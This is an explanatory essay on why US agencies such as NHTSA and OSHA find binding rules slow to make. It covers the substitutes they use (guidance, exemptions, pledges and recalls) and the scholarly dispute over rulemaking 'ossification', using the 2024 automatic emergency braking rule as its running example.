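# Why regulators struggle to write rules for fast-moving technology, and what they use instead

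## How an agency makes a binding rule, and what it can use instead

Legislatures give regulatory agencies the detailed work of governing fields such as car safety, medicines, aviation and chemicals. An agency's strongest tool is the binding rule, which has the force of law and which the agency can issue only after a procedure set by law. That procedure often takes years, during which a driver-assistance system or an AI model can change several times. Agencies therefore govern much new technology by other means, such as publishing advice, granting exemptions from old rules, welcoming promises from industry, and acting against a product after it has hurt someone. These substitutes usually arrive sooner than a rule would, but it is less clear whether they give firms duties that anyone can enforce. Much of the current argument over AI regulation is about that question.

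The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal car safety regulator, has used all of these instruments, sometimes on the same piece of equipment. One example is automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an imminent crash and software applies the brakes if the driver does not. NHTSA first rated the technology for car buyers, then announced an industry pledge to install it, and in May 2024 made it compulsory.

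### From statute to compliance date

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. NHTSA's come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which requires safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. To be objective, a standard must rely on a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. NHTSA's braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), therefore specifies the posture of the pedestrian dummy and the radar reflectivity of the dummy car. An agency normally chooses what to regulate and when, within the limits of its statute, but Congress took that choice away for braking. An infrastructure law of November 2021 ordered the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles.

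A federal agency makes a binding rule through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the *Administrative Procedure Act* (text at the National Archives). The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may then send in written comments. The agency must consider them and publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

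NHTSA published its braking proposal on 13 June 2023 and received over 1,000 comments, some of which changed the rule. NHTSA had assumed that every car would need only a software upgrade. Commenters persuaded it that some cars would need extra hardware, so it added the cost of a second sensor for five percent of the fleet. Commenters disagreed most sharply over the deadline. The proposal gave carmakers three years, and a fourth for the hardest night-time pedestrian tests. Honda, Nissan and others wanted at least seven years, while Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, wanted one year for most of the requirements. NHTSA settled on about five, reasoning that a shorter deadline would force expensive redesigns outside the normal product cycle.

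The White House also reviews rules with large stakes, once as a draft proposal and again as a draft final rule. President Reagan set up this review in 1981, and an order that President Clinton signed in 1993 still governs it, with amendments. As originally issued, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (Federal Register, 1993) requires an agency to send each "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the president's budget office. For an economically significant rule, broadly one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency must also estimate the costs and benefits of the rule and of the feasible alternatives. OIRA has 90 days to review the rule. The budget director can add 30 days once, and the agency head can ask for an extension of any length. The agency may not publish the rule until OIRA clears it or the review period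 ends.

*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey of regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 449 of these reviews in 2025, including 98 of economically significant rules. A review typically took about two and a half months. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* found that, in the years it sampled between 2002 and 2012, formal review averaged only 3 to 9 percent of the time needed to make economically significant rules. Independent agencies, which Congress set at some distance from the president, were exempt from review until February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended it to them, exempting only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

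The braking rule counted as significant even by the $200 million threshold that Crews records for 2023 to 2025. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost about $354 million a year. It also estimated that the systems would prevent 362 deaths and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles, and it calculated a net benefit of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion.

The final rule appeared on 9 May 2024 and took effect that July, but carmakers need not comply until 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have a year longer. Most of the later dispute took place between the effective date and the compliance date. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law-firm commentary (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), recounts that carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024, and that in November the agency granted parts of their petitions but left the rule largely unchanged.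 The dispute then went to court. A person harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to strike it down, and the court may do so if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statute, infringed the Constitution or skipped a required step. A court can also order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed.

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to review the braking rule. A new administration took office three days later, and in February it asked the court to put the case on hold so that it could review the rule itself. The carmakers did not object, and the court agreed. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

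An agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule has to go through notice and comment again. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA began this process for its automatic emergency braking rule, proposing to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final version, although the agency's press release is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Congress has a shorter route, since it can overturn a rule by a fast-track joint resolution or forbid the agency to spend money on it.

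### Guidance and the other substitutes

A federal appeals court wrote in 1987, in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that a rule made through this procedure is "binding upon all persons, and on the courts". In a guidance document, an agency explains how it reads the law or how it intends to use its discretion. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance from notice and comment and from the 30-day wait, so an agency can publish a document one month and replace it the next. But guidance is not legally binding. To penalise a firm, the agency has to show that the firm broke the statute or a binding rule, and a departure from the guidance does not prove that.

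An exemption is permission for a named firm or activity to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by firms that carries no legal penalty of its own. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make low-speed automatic braking standard. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on 2 December 2026 by IIHS, the insurers' crash-research institute, reported that they had reached the last milestone. NHTSA had still gone ahead with a rule, because the pledge covered speeds only up to about 25 miles per hour and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above that.

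The remaining substitute is to act after harm has occurred. The main way to do this is a recall, an order or agreement to repair products already on the market because they contain a safety defect. Other ways include investigations, reporting orders and lawsuits. Lawyers often call guidance and pledges "soft law". The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) applies the term to a June 2026 federal scheme that lets AI companies submit new models for government review before release, because a company that declines faces no legal penalty.

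### Four questions to ask of any instrument

The name of an instrument is a poor guide to its strength. Four questions do better:

1. Does a text bind the firm?
2. Can anyone check whether the firm complies?
3. Who can penalise a breach, and how heavily?
4. Can the firm withdraw from the duty or rewrite it?

A firm has an enforceable obligation when a text binds it, someone can check whether it complies, someone can penalise a breach, and the firm cannot drop the duty at will. Failing one condition can undermine the other three. For example, a binding duty that nobody can check depends on the firm's honesty, and a promise that outsiders can check precisely is worth little if the firm can withdraw it just before the check.

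Take an invented case. A company makes delivery robots that travel on the pavement, and an agency with powers like NHTSA's wants manufacturers to test the emergency stop before they sell a robot. The duty would read quite differently in each instrument:

- **Binding rule:** "From 1 September 2029 no manufacturer may sell a delivery robot unless the model has stopped within one metre in each of 20 runs of the test in Appendix A. Manufacturers must keep the results for ten years."
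- **Guidance:** "The agency recommends that manufacturers test the emergency stop before sale, and regards 20 runs of the test in Appendix A as good practice."
- **Exemption:** "For two years the company may sell up to 500 robots without the hand brake that our rules require, provided that it tests the emergency stop of each one before sale and sends us the results every quarter."
- **Voluntary commitment:** "We, the undersigned companies, will test the emergency stop of every new model before sale."
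- **Recall:** "The emergency stop on this model fails in heavy rain. The company must notify every owner and repair all 4,000 robots free of charge."

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Can anyone check? | Who can penalise? | Can the firm withdraw or rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Yes, every manufacturer | Yes: the agency can demand the records, or buy a robot and repeat the test | The agency, with civil penalties and a ban on sale | No |
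| Guidance | No | Only if the firm shares its results | Nobody, for ignoring the advice alone | It can ignore the advice; only the agency can rewrite it |
| Exemption | Yes, the firm that holds it | Yes, through the quarterly results | The agency, by ending the permission | It can give up the exemption and fit the hand brake; it cannot change the conditions |
| Voluntary commitment | No | Only as far as the firms publish results or admit an outsider | Customers and the press; a regulator, if the promise misled buyers | Yes, at any time |
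| Recall | Yes, but only to repair | Yes: the agency can count the repairs | The agency, with civil penalties | No, though it can contest the defect finding in court |

Breaching a binding duty can bring heavy penalties. For a car company that violates the inspection and record-keeping section of the safety statute, the maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

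Several of these answers depend on the wording above. A rule that required only "adequate" testing would bind every manufacturer just as firmly, but nobody could easily show a breach. The "no" for binding rules in the last column means that a firm cannot release itself from a rule. It can still petition, sue and lobby to get the rule changed. Carmakers petitioned and sued over the braking rule, and its deadline may now move by two years.

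The exemption looks surprisingly strong here because the older hand brake rule would otherwise keep the company's robots off the market, so the company accepts the test. With a new technology, an agency often has no such rule to waive and therefore nothing to offer in exchange for testing. A recall is strictly binding, but it doesn't require companies to test. A company that never tested its emergency stop has nothing to repair until a defect is discovered, possibly when a robot fails to stop for someone. Fear of a recall may well push companies to test, but the strength of that incentive depends on how likely they think it is that a defect will be discovered.

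The European Union would divide the same duty between a law and a technical standard. The European Commission proposes the law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt it. For many products the law contains only general requirements, for example that a machine must have a reliable emergency stop. The Commission then asks European standards bodies, private organisations in which industry engineers do much of the drafting, to write the detailed test. Once the Commission has accepted the finished standard, a manufacturer that follows it gets a legal presumption that its product complies with the law. The standard is not formally binding, so a manufacturer may use another method if it can show that the method meets the law. National authorities check products and impose penalties. The technical detail can change without a new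 law, which suits a fast-moving product, but until the standards bodies finish, manufacturers have a general duty and no agreed test for it.

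## Why the procedure discourages rules: courts, the White House and Congress

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires fairly little of an agency in notice-and-comment rulemaking. Most of the work now involved in a large US rule, including the cost-benefit analysis, the White House review and the hundreds of pages of explanation, was added later. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued that these additions had become so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways to avoid rulemaking. He called the problem ossification (hardening into bone), a term he took from E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

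### McGarity's argument

McGarity made the argument again to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013). Agencies, he said, at first used the 1946 procedure to impose requirements so efficiently that they took industry by surprise, and by the end of the 1970s business groups were campaigning for "reform". These groups mostly failed to change the substance of the safety and environmental statutes, but they had more success changing the procedure.

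Congress now requires agencies to study how a significant rule will affect small businesses, and since 1996 courts have been able to check whether they did. A 1995 law requires a cost-benefit analysis for any rule that may cost state and local governments or the private sector more than $100 million. Presidents added their own requirements, which were light under Ford and Carter but became much heavier in 1981, when Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of every major rule. McGarity estimates that this analysis alone can take a year or more of one person's time for an important rule, and that a thorough analysis can cost over $1 million. The White House then reviews the result.

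Judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", just as they could in 1946, but they now demand more of the agency. According to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016), a law review article, a challenger in 1946 had to show that no plausible set of facts could support the rule. Under what lawyers now call "hard look" review, the agency has to show that it had good enough reasons when it acted. It can lose because it overlooked an important aspect of the problem or failed to answer a significant comment.

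Suppose an agency proposes that delivery robots must stop within one metre, and a manufacturer's consultants file 300 pages about wet leaves, cobblestones and sloping kerbs. Most of the points may be trivial, but the agency cannot tell which one a judge will decide, two years later, was important and ignored, so it answers them all. McGarity describes preambles hundreds of pages long, and cases in which an agency asked for public comment on its summary of the previous comments.

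When a rule loses in court, the judge usually sends it back to the agency for a better explanation. McGarity argues that experienced managers fear this almost as much as losing the rule for good, because by then the staff have moved to other projects and the political moment may have passed. They therefore write every important rule to survive the harshest reviewer they can imagine. When they see how much work that takes, they use another tool if the law gives them one. The Federal Trade Commission makes policy through individual enforcement cases. Other agencies issue guidance, or "interim final" rules that take effect before anyone has commented and that the agency may never finalise.

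The same procedural burdens discourage agencies from revising a rule once they have finished it, which matters for technology that keeps changing. The EPA has a legal duty to re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, and McGarity says it has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit pushing it to do so. Agencies also have less reason to try temporary or experimental rules if undoing one takes as much work as issuing it.

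McGarity concedes that routine rulemaking works. The EPA approves hundreds of limits on pesticide residues every year, and even many rules officially classed as "major" get through reasonably well. His claim covers only "high stakes" rules, which launch or greatly expand a programme or set a costly precedent, and on which firms will spend heavily to win. This makes the claim harder to test, because a count of all rules provides little evidence for or against it. It also makes the claim more relevant here, because the first binding rule for a new technology will often be high-stakes.

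McGarity's case against the White House is the hardest part of his argument to check. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, agreed in its 1993 recommendation *Improving the Environment for Agency Rulemaking* that presidential review "can unduly slow the entire system of rulemaking". Yet formal review took only a small share of the total time in Legal Planet's sample. McGarity would reply that the damage happens earlier, when officials decide not to propose a rule because they expect OIRA to resist it. That is plausible, and agency officials have told him so, but measuring review times can't confirm or refute it.

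### Car safety, 1966 to 2002

Scholars' most cited example of ossification is NHTSA. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, and the lawyer David Harfst told its early history in a 1990 book and updated it in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017). In 1966 Congress voted unanimously to create a "technology-forcing" regulator, one that would make carmakers adopt safety features they would not have pursued on their own. The agency lost in court on its two most ambitious standards, which covered antilock brakes for heavy vehicles and "passive restraints", such as airbags, that protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. It lost six of its ten rulemaking cases decided between 1968 and 1978.

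The best known of these is *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972. The court rejected most of the carmakers' objections to the passive restraint standard. But it sent the standard back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy closely enough for the test to be "objective", as the 1966 Act requires. The 2024 braking rule meets the same requirement by describing its dummies in minute detail.

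The antilock ruling was probably more damaging, because NHTSA could not fix the problem by writing a better specification. In 1978 another appeals court held that the agency needed more convincing data from vehicles already using the systems before it could require them. Manufacturers then had little reason to build the systems that would have supplied the data. One American maker's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. Europe and Australia kept developing the technology, and by 1991 NHTSA could cite about 2.4 million units in use there. It required antilock brakes in 1995. In 2009 it shortened the required stopping distance for nearly all tractor-trailers to about what it had first proposed in 1971.

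Congress turned against the agency too. The Chrysler ruling had left in place the restraint standard's ignition interlock option, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated them. In October 1974 Congress banned them, along with any belt buzzer lasting more than eight seconds, although safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. The same law strengthened NHTSA's power over recalls, and the courts also tended to side with the agency on them. Vehicle recalls rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to over 39 million in 1976–1980. Inside the agency, lawyers and cost-benefit analysts took over from engineers, and the head of rulemaking was moved to a research station in rural Ohio.

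NHTSA revived the passive restraint standard and let manufacturers choose the technology. Many chose automatic seat belts that a passenger could unbuckle. In 1981 the Reagan administration, which wanted fewer rules, cancelled the standard, arguing that people would unbuckle the belts and that there was therefore no clear safety gain. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court unanimously found the cancellation arbitrary. The Court held that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have explained why it did not require airbags instead.

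*State Farm* set out the standard test for hard look review and applied it to repeals as strictly as to new rules. This protects final rules but not those an agency never finishes, and courts very rarely order an agency to start one. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter and was a former ally of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, left many proposals pending in 1981, and her successors could easily drop them. They seldom had to refuse anything outright. In one episode that Mashaw and Harfst take from the political scientist Marissa Golden, engineers proposed a child-resistant hook for rear seats that would cost a dollar a car, and the administrator kept sending the proposal back and asking for one that cost 97 cents.

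Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age". The Reagan cuts had removed nearly a third of NHTSA's professional staff. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat with close ties to the car industry, chaired the House committee that oversaw the agency from 1981 to 1995 and blocked almost every bill that would have ordered it to act. NHTSA kept publishing rules, but few had a measurable effect. NHTSA's own 2004 study found that about 98 percent of the cost its standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force in 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them.

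### Rules that spread what carmakers already used

Congress passed eight laws between 1991 and 2012 that told NHTSA to write particular rules, and the agency issued eight major rules between 2003 and 2013. By then it had learned to pick technology the industry already had. The clearest example is electronic stability control, in which a computer brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Congress ordered a standard in 2005, and NHTSA proposed one in September 2006 and issued the final rule seven months later.

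NHTSA could write the stability control rule quickly because it took its definition of the technology from an engineering society's document and based its test on systems already on sale, 98 percent of which passed. Manufacturers had also fitted stability control to 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. The rule required it on all light vehicles from 2012, with a few exceptions. NHTSA expected universal stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year and credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of them. The rule's share depends on the assumption that manufacturers would otherwise have stayed at 71 percent permanently. Mashaw and Harfst extend the earlier trend and conclude that the industry would have reached full adoption without a rule between 2012 and 2015.

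They call such rules "illusory", which seems to me too harsh.

It is worthwhile to get a technology that saves thousands of lives a year a few years earlier. The rule is also fully enforceable. It binds every manufacturer, anyone can repeat the test, NHTSA can penalise a breach, and a firm that needs to cut costs cannot drop the system from its cheapest model. But the agency gave up trying to require something that carmakers were not already planning to do.

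In return, NHTSA avoided long court fights with the industry. From the mid-1980s to 2015, no major carmaker or carmakers' association pursued a challenge to one of its rules all the way to a court judgment. The 2024 braking rule went well beyond the industry's own pledge, and the carmakers' trade association sued.

Even a modest rule could run into trouble with both the White House and the courts. In 2000 Congress ordered a standard for tyre pressure warnings. NHTSA wanted sensors in each tyre, which it expected to save 124 lives a year. OIRA sent the draft back and pressed for a cheaper method that used the antilock brakes. That method would give a warning in only about half of cases and save 79 lives. NHTSA compromised by allowing either method for the first few years. In 2003 a federal appeals court struck down the cheaper option that the White House had pushed for, ruling it arbitrary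 and contrary to the statute.

### Coglianese's objection

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, testified at the same 2013 hearing as McGarity and disputed the whole account. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), he accepts that NHTSA's output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. But the timing does not fit the theory. The agency lost three cases in 1972, including *Chrysler*, and then issued an average of 56 final rules a year over the next four years. Its proposals dropped sharply only after October 1974, when Congress banned the interlock.

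He also thinks NHTSA had less to fear from the courts than the story suggests. He found 23 decisions on challenges to car safety rules since 1967, which implies that any given rule had about a 2 percent chance of ending in a ruling. NHTSA won outright in 61 percent of those decisions. After *Chrysler*, the agency reissued the standard with a better dummy in about nine months. Recalls also did not replace rules in the way Mashaw and Harfst had claimed. Manufacturers initiate many recalls. The defect recalls that NHTSA initiated fell just after the 1972 defeats, but over the longer run they rose along with the number of vehicles on the road.

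Coglianese offers three other explanations. A new agency writes a burst of rules because it starts with none, and some of NHTSA's first rules merely copied industry standards. Public support for car safety regulation weakened after the interlock and the 1973–1975 recession. And NHTSA's budget for operations and research shrank from 1972.

Mashaw and Harfst reply that totals don't show what the rules required. They argue that few companies sued in later years because the agency had stopped asking for things worth suing over, so their theory predicts a low rate of litigation. They add that the real question is how an agency changes its tools when courts and politicians reward some and punish others, which only a close study of one agency can show. Their later figures on recalls address part of the objection. Defect recalls that followed a NHTSA investigation covered an average of 3.9 million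 vehicles a year in 1966–1985 and 8.2 million in 1986–2015, a rise of about 110 percent, while the number of registered vehicles rose by 64 percent.

Coglianese does have a good point about the quiet years, drawn from the same 2004 study that Mashaw and Harfst rely on. The average cost of safety standards per car rose from $268 in 1968–1978 to $760 in 1991–2001. Most of the increase came from the two upgrades, which brought in dual airbags and a moving side-impact test. Mashaw and Harfst classify these under standards from before 1974, but a carmaker that had to fit two airbags would have regarded the requirement as new. However, Congress ordered the airbags, in 1991, and they were already in widespread use by then.

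The timing evidence counts against the claim that one ruling in 1972 paralysed the agency. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the three branches together taught NHTSA to avoid ambitious rules, since the interlock ban was an act of Congress. Mashaw and Harfst describe the Ice Age as "massively over-determined", with hostile appointees, a hostile committee chairman and the memory of lost cases all discouraging ambitious rules. One agency's history is not enough to separate these causes, but the difference matters for reform. If procedure was the main obstacle, simplifying it should bring ambitious rules back. If the main obstacle was weak public support or a shrinking budget, a simpler procedure would mostly help an agency that already had political backing.

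### What changed from 2024 to 2026

*State Farm* makes new rules and repeals about equally hard to defend. The recent changes are less even.

For 40 years, under a ruling called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency. The ruling leaves NHTSA fairly secure, because its statute plainly tells it to set car safety standards. It is a bigger problem for an agency that wants to apply an old law to a product the law's drafters never imagined.

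*Loper Bright* also makes some repeals harder. *Chevron* itself had upheld a decision by Reagan's EPA to relax its reading of the Clean Air Act. Now, if an agency wants to repeal a rule because it has reread its statute and concluded that the rule was never authorised, it has to convince a judge that the new reading is the best one. A repeal based only on evidence or policy still faces only the *State Farm* test.

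Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held in *Corner Post* that the general six-year limit for suing over a rule begins when the rule first harms the person suing. A company founded last year can therefore challenge a rule from the 1990s. That makes old rules less secure, although some statutes, including NHTSA's, set much shorter deadlines.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, of 31 January 2025, requires an agency to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new rule it proposes, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings. The order's definition of a regulation includes guidance, which makes it harder for agencies to avoid these requirements in the usual way, by issuing guidance instead of a rule. The order does not change the law on repeal, so an agency generally has to take each of the ten repeals through notice and comment and defend it under *State Farm*.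 An agency with many obsolete rules can manage this. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, has been deleting rules on telegraphs and phone booths. For an agency whose old rules still have defenders, one new rule could lead to several disputes over repeals.

Executive Order 14215 brought independent agencies under OIRA review, for repeals as well as new rules. It also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on federal employees, including those at independent agencies.

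The White House has since lightened its own review of repeals. OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025), a memorandum from the president's budget office, sets out a faster track for deregulation than the normal 90-day limit, with a presumptive deadline of 28 days, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The acting head of OIRA justified the change by the "significant costs associated with the ossification of the regulatory process", as The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes the memorandum. McGarity had used the same diagnosis to argue for lighter review of protective rules, but the memorandum speeds up only the removal or loosening of rules.

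A president can waive only the steps that presidents added. Congress requires notice and comment, but OIRA has looked for a way around that too. The 1946 Act lets an agency skip comments for "good cause", and OIRA has encouraged agencies to use this exception to repeal rules they consider unlawful on their face under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* warned that agencies should use the exception "only in the rarest of circumstances", even though the group favours deregulation. Relying on *Loper Bright* is also awkward, because under that ruling judges give no special weight to an agency's own opinion that a rule is unlawful.

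Results so far suggest that efforts to stop new rules have worked better than efforts to speed up repeals. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance* reported with approval that new rulemaking had "frozen" in 2025, but said that sweeping quick reversals had "yet to materialize". The most substantial rollbacks had come from Congress, which overturned 16 Biden-era rules by joint resolution. Such a resolution needs no evidence and faces no hard-look review in court. It also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it in a new law.

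Congress can use the fast track only on recent rules, and by 2025 the braking rule of May 2024 was too old. NHTSA could not simply repeal it either, because Congress had ordered a braking standard. The agency therefore had to change it through notice and comment, and it proposed the later deadline 22 months after the administration took office.

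## How slow rulemaking is: the measurements and the dispute over them

NHTSA issued its automatic braking rule 11 months after proposing it and two and a half years after Congress passed the law requiring it. The current compliance deadline is nearly eight years after that law. The measured speed of rulemaking depends on when researchers start and stop counting and which rules they include. They have made different choices, and their figures for a typical rule range from under a year to more than seven years.

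### Forty years of Interior Department rules

Much of the early evidence for ossification came from case studies, such as Mashaw and Harfst's history of NHTSA. Jason Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Yackee, a political scientist, doubted that a few famous failures represented rulemaking as a whole. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they collected every rule they could find that the Interior Department had put out for public comment from 1950 to 1990, and matched the 2,792 proposals with their final versions. They chose Interior because its four main rule-writing agencies, which deal with Native American affairs, public land, wildlife and national parks, existed throughout the period. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) feature in many more complaints about ossification, but both date from 1970, so neither has earlier rules for comparison.

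McGarity and others date the problem to the mid-1970s, so Yackee and Yackee compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones. If the theory held for rulemaking in general, the later period should show fewer rules, more abandoned proposals, longer waits and more use of informal documents.

The department proposed an average of 72 rules a year in 1955–1975 and 111 a year in 1976–1990, a rise of 54 percent, and its final rules rose by 52 percent. But much of the growth came from new laws. The Fish and Wildlife Service nearly tripled its proposals, mainly because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. Without that agency, the department's total rose by only about 13 percent, and a new office that regulated surface mining under a 1977 law more than accounts for that increase. The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service proposed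 fewer rules than before, while their budgets were shrinking. So an agency with a new mandate could still write many rules after 1976, but it is much less clear whether an agency with an old mandate found it as easy as before.

Agencies also kept turning most of their proposals into final rules, nearly 89 percent in the earlier period and nearly 88 percent in the later one.

The data fit the theory better on speed. Before 1976 the Interior Department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90 percent within a year. Afterwards it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee accept that rulemaking slowed but doubt that it became too slow. McGarity had described one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, and five years as the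 troubling modern figure. Only 17 of the Interior rules, under 1 percent, took five years or more.

The extra time brought the public fuller answers to its comments. The average Park Service final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could deal with public comments in a single sentence, without saying whether it had received any. In 1986 it used nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House.

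Whether agencies had switched to informal documents was the hardest question to test, because nobody keeps a full list of them. Yackee and Yackee counted what they could find: regulations published without comment, Fish and Wildlife Service news releases, published legal decisions and opinions, and orders signed by the Secretary of the Interior. None of these showed a lasting rise after 1976. But the count leaves out staff manuals, speeches and unpublished policy statements, which an agency that wanted to avoid attention would probably use.

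They also interviewed 11 Interior officials in 2010, and none regarded informal documents as a substitute for rules. The officials' main reason was *Chevron*, under which courts gave an agency's reading of a statute much more weight if it had gone through notice and comment. *Loper Bright* took away most of that advantage in 2024, so officials might well answer differently today.

Agencies across the federal government were already moving somewhat away from public comment. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell 2007) used 20 years of entries in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list in which federal agencies report the rules they are working on. It found that agencies still used notice and comment a great deal, but that a wide range of them had increasingly issued binding rules without asking for comments first.

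### Pierce's reply

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, answered Yackee and Yackee in the same issue of the law review. His *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) argues that nothing in their study contradicts the theory, because they counted the wrong rules. Like McGarity, he confines ossification to high-stakes rules, which he equates roughly with the hundred or so economically significant ones that agencies issue each year. He admits that he and other supporters have often stated the theory more broadly. Confining it this way makes a large difference to any average, because in 2001, by O'Connell's figures, agencies issued 70 significant rules and 3,383 others.

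Yackee and Yackee have a partial answer in their earlier study of rules from across the government between 1983 and 2006, which found that economically significant rules were no more likely than others to be delayed. But that study, like the Interior one, measured time only from the published proposal, and Pierce thinks the worst delay comes before then. A court may reject a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, or that rests on data the agency did not disclose in it. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore does most of the work before it publishes the proposal. Pierce cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. The rules took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it, and the EPA then kept amending many of them for years.

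Pierce applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior rules and concludes that "within two years" should read "within six to eight years". That is hard to accept, because a pollution standard for a whole industry needs far more preparation than a rule about signs in a park. Interior also finished most of its rules within a year of proposing them, so even on the EPA's ratio those rules would have taken less than four years in all.

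Pierce also rejects 1976 as the dividing line. In the 1960s and early 1970s, lower courts were already demanding trial-like hearings and very long written explanations, and Supreme Court rulings in 1973 and 1978 stopped them from ordering the hearings. On his account, the "before" period was already partly ossified, and agencies got some relief in the "after" period. He calls the slowdown that Yackee and Yackee found relatively small, even though the share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half, which is the best evidence for his side in the dataset.

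Pierce suggests using the deadlines that Congress sets to judge whether rulemaking is too slow. He cites a 1985 study which found that the EPA had met 17 percent of its 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. But a missed deadline doesn't always show that an agency was slow, because Congress sometimes sets dates that no agency could meet. Pierce also compares NHTSA, which took almost 20 years to write a rule on one well-known hazard, with a federal board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and it cut explosions by 80 percent within five years. This comparison relies on the kind of selected case that Yackee and Yackee had objected to.

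Yackee and Yackee had already conceded many of these points. They had no way to measure work done before a proposal or to observe rules that agencies decided never to propose. An 88 percent completion rate might mean that proposals rarely run into trouble, or equally that officials propose only what they expect to finish. McGarity told them over dinner that he was claiming rulemaking is worse than it should be, not that it had become worse. They remark that this claim may not be testable.

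### Workplace safety standards

In his reply, Pierce called for a systematic study of important rules from start to finish. Three months earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, had published a similar study of a single agency. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, and measures the time each took from OSHA's first public announcement that it was working on the standard.

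The OSHA standards GAO studied took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, including 39 months after the proposal. The slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years. OSHA began work on it in July 1977, proposed it in 1986 and issued it in August 1996. The quickest took 15 months. It set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, and in 1992 an appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. Officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule again.

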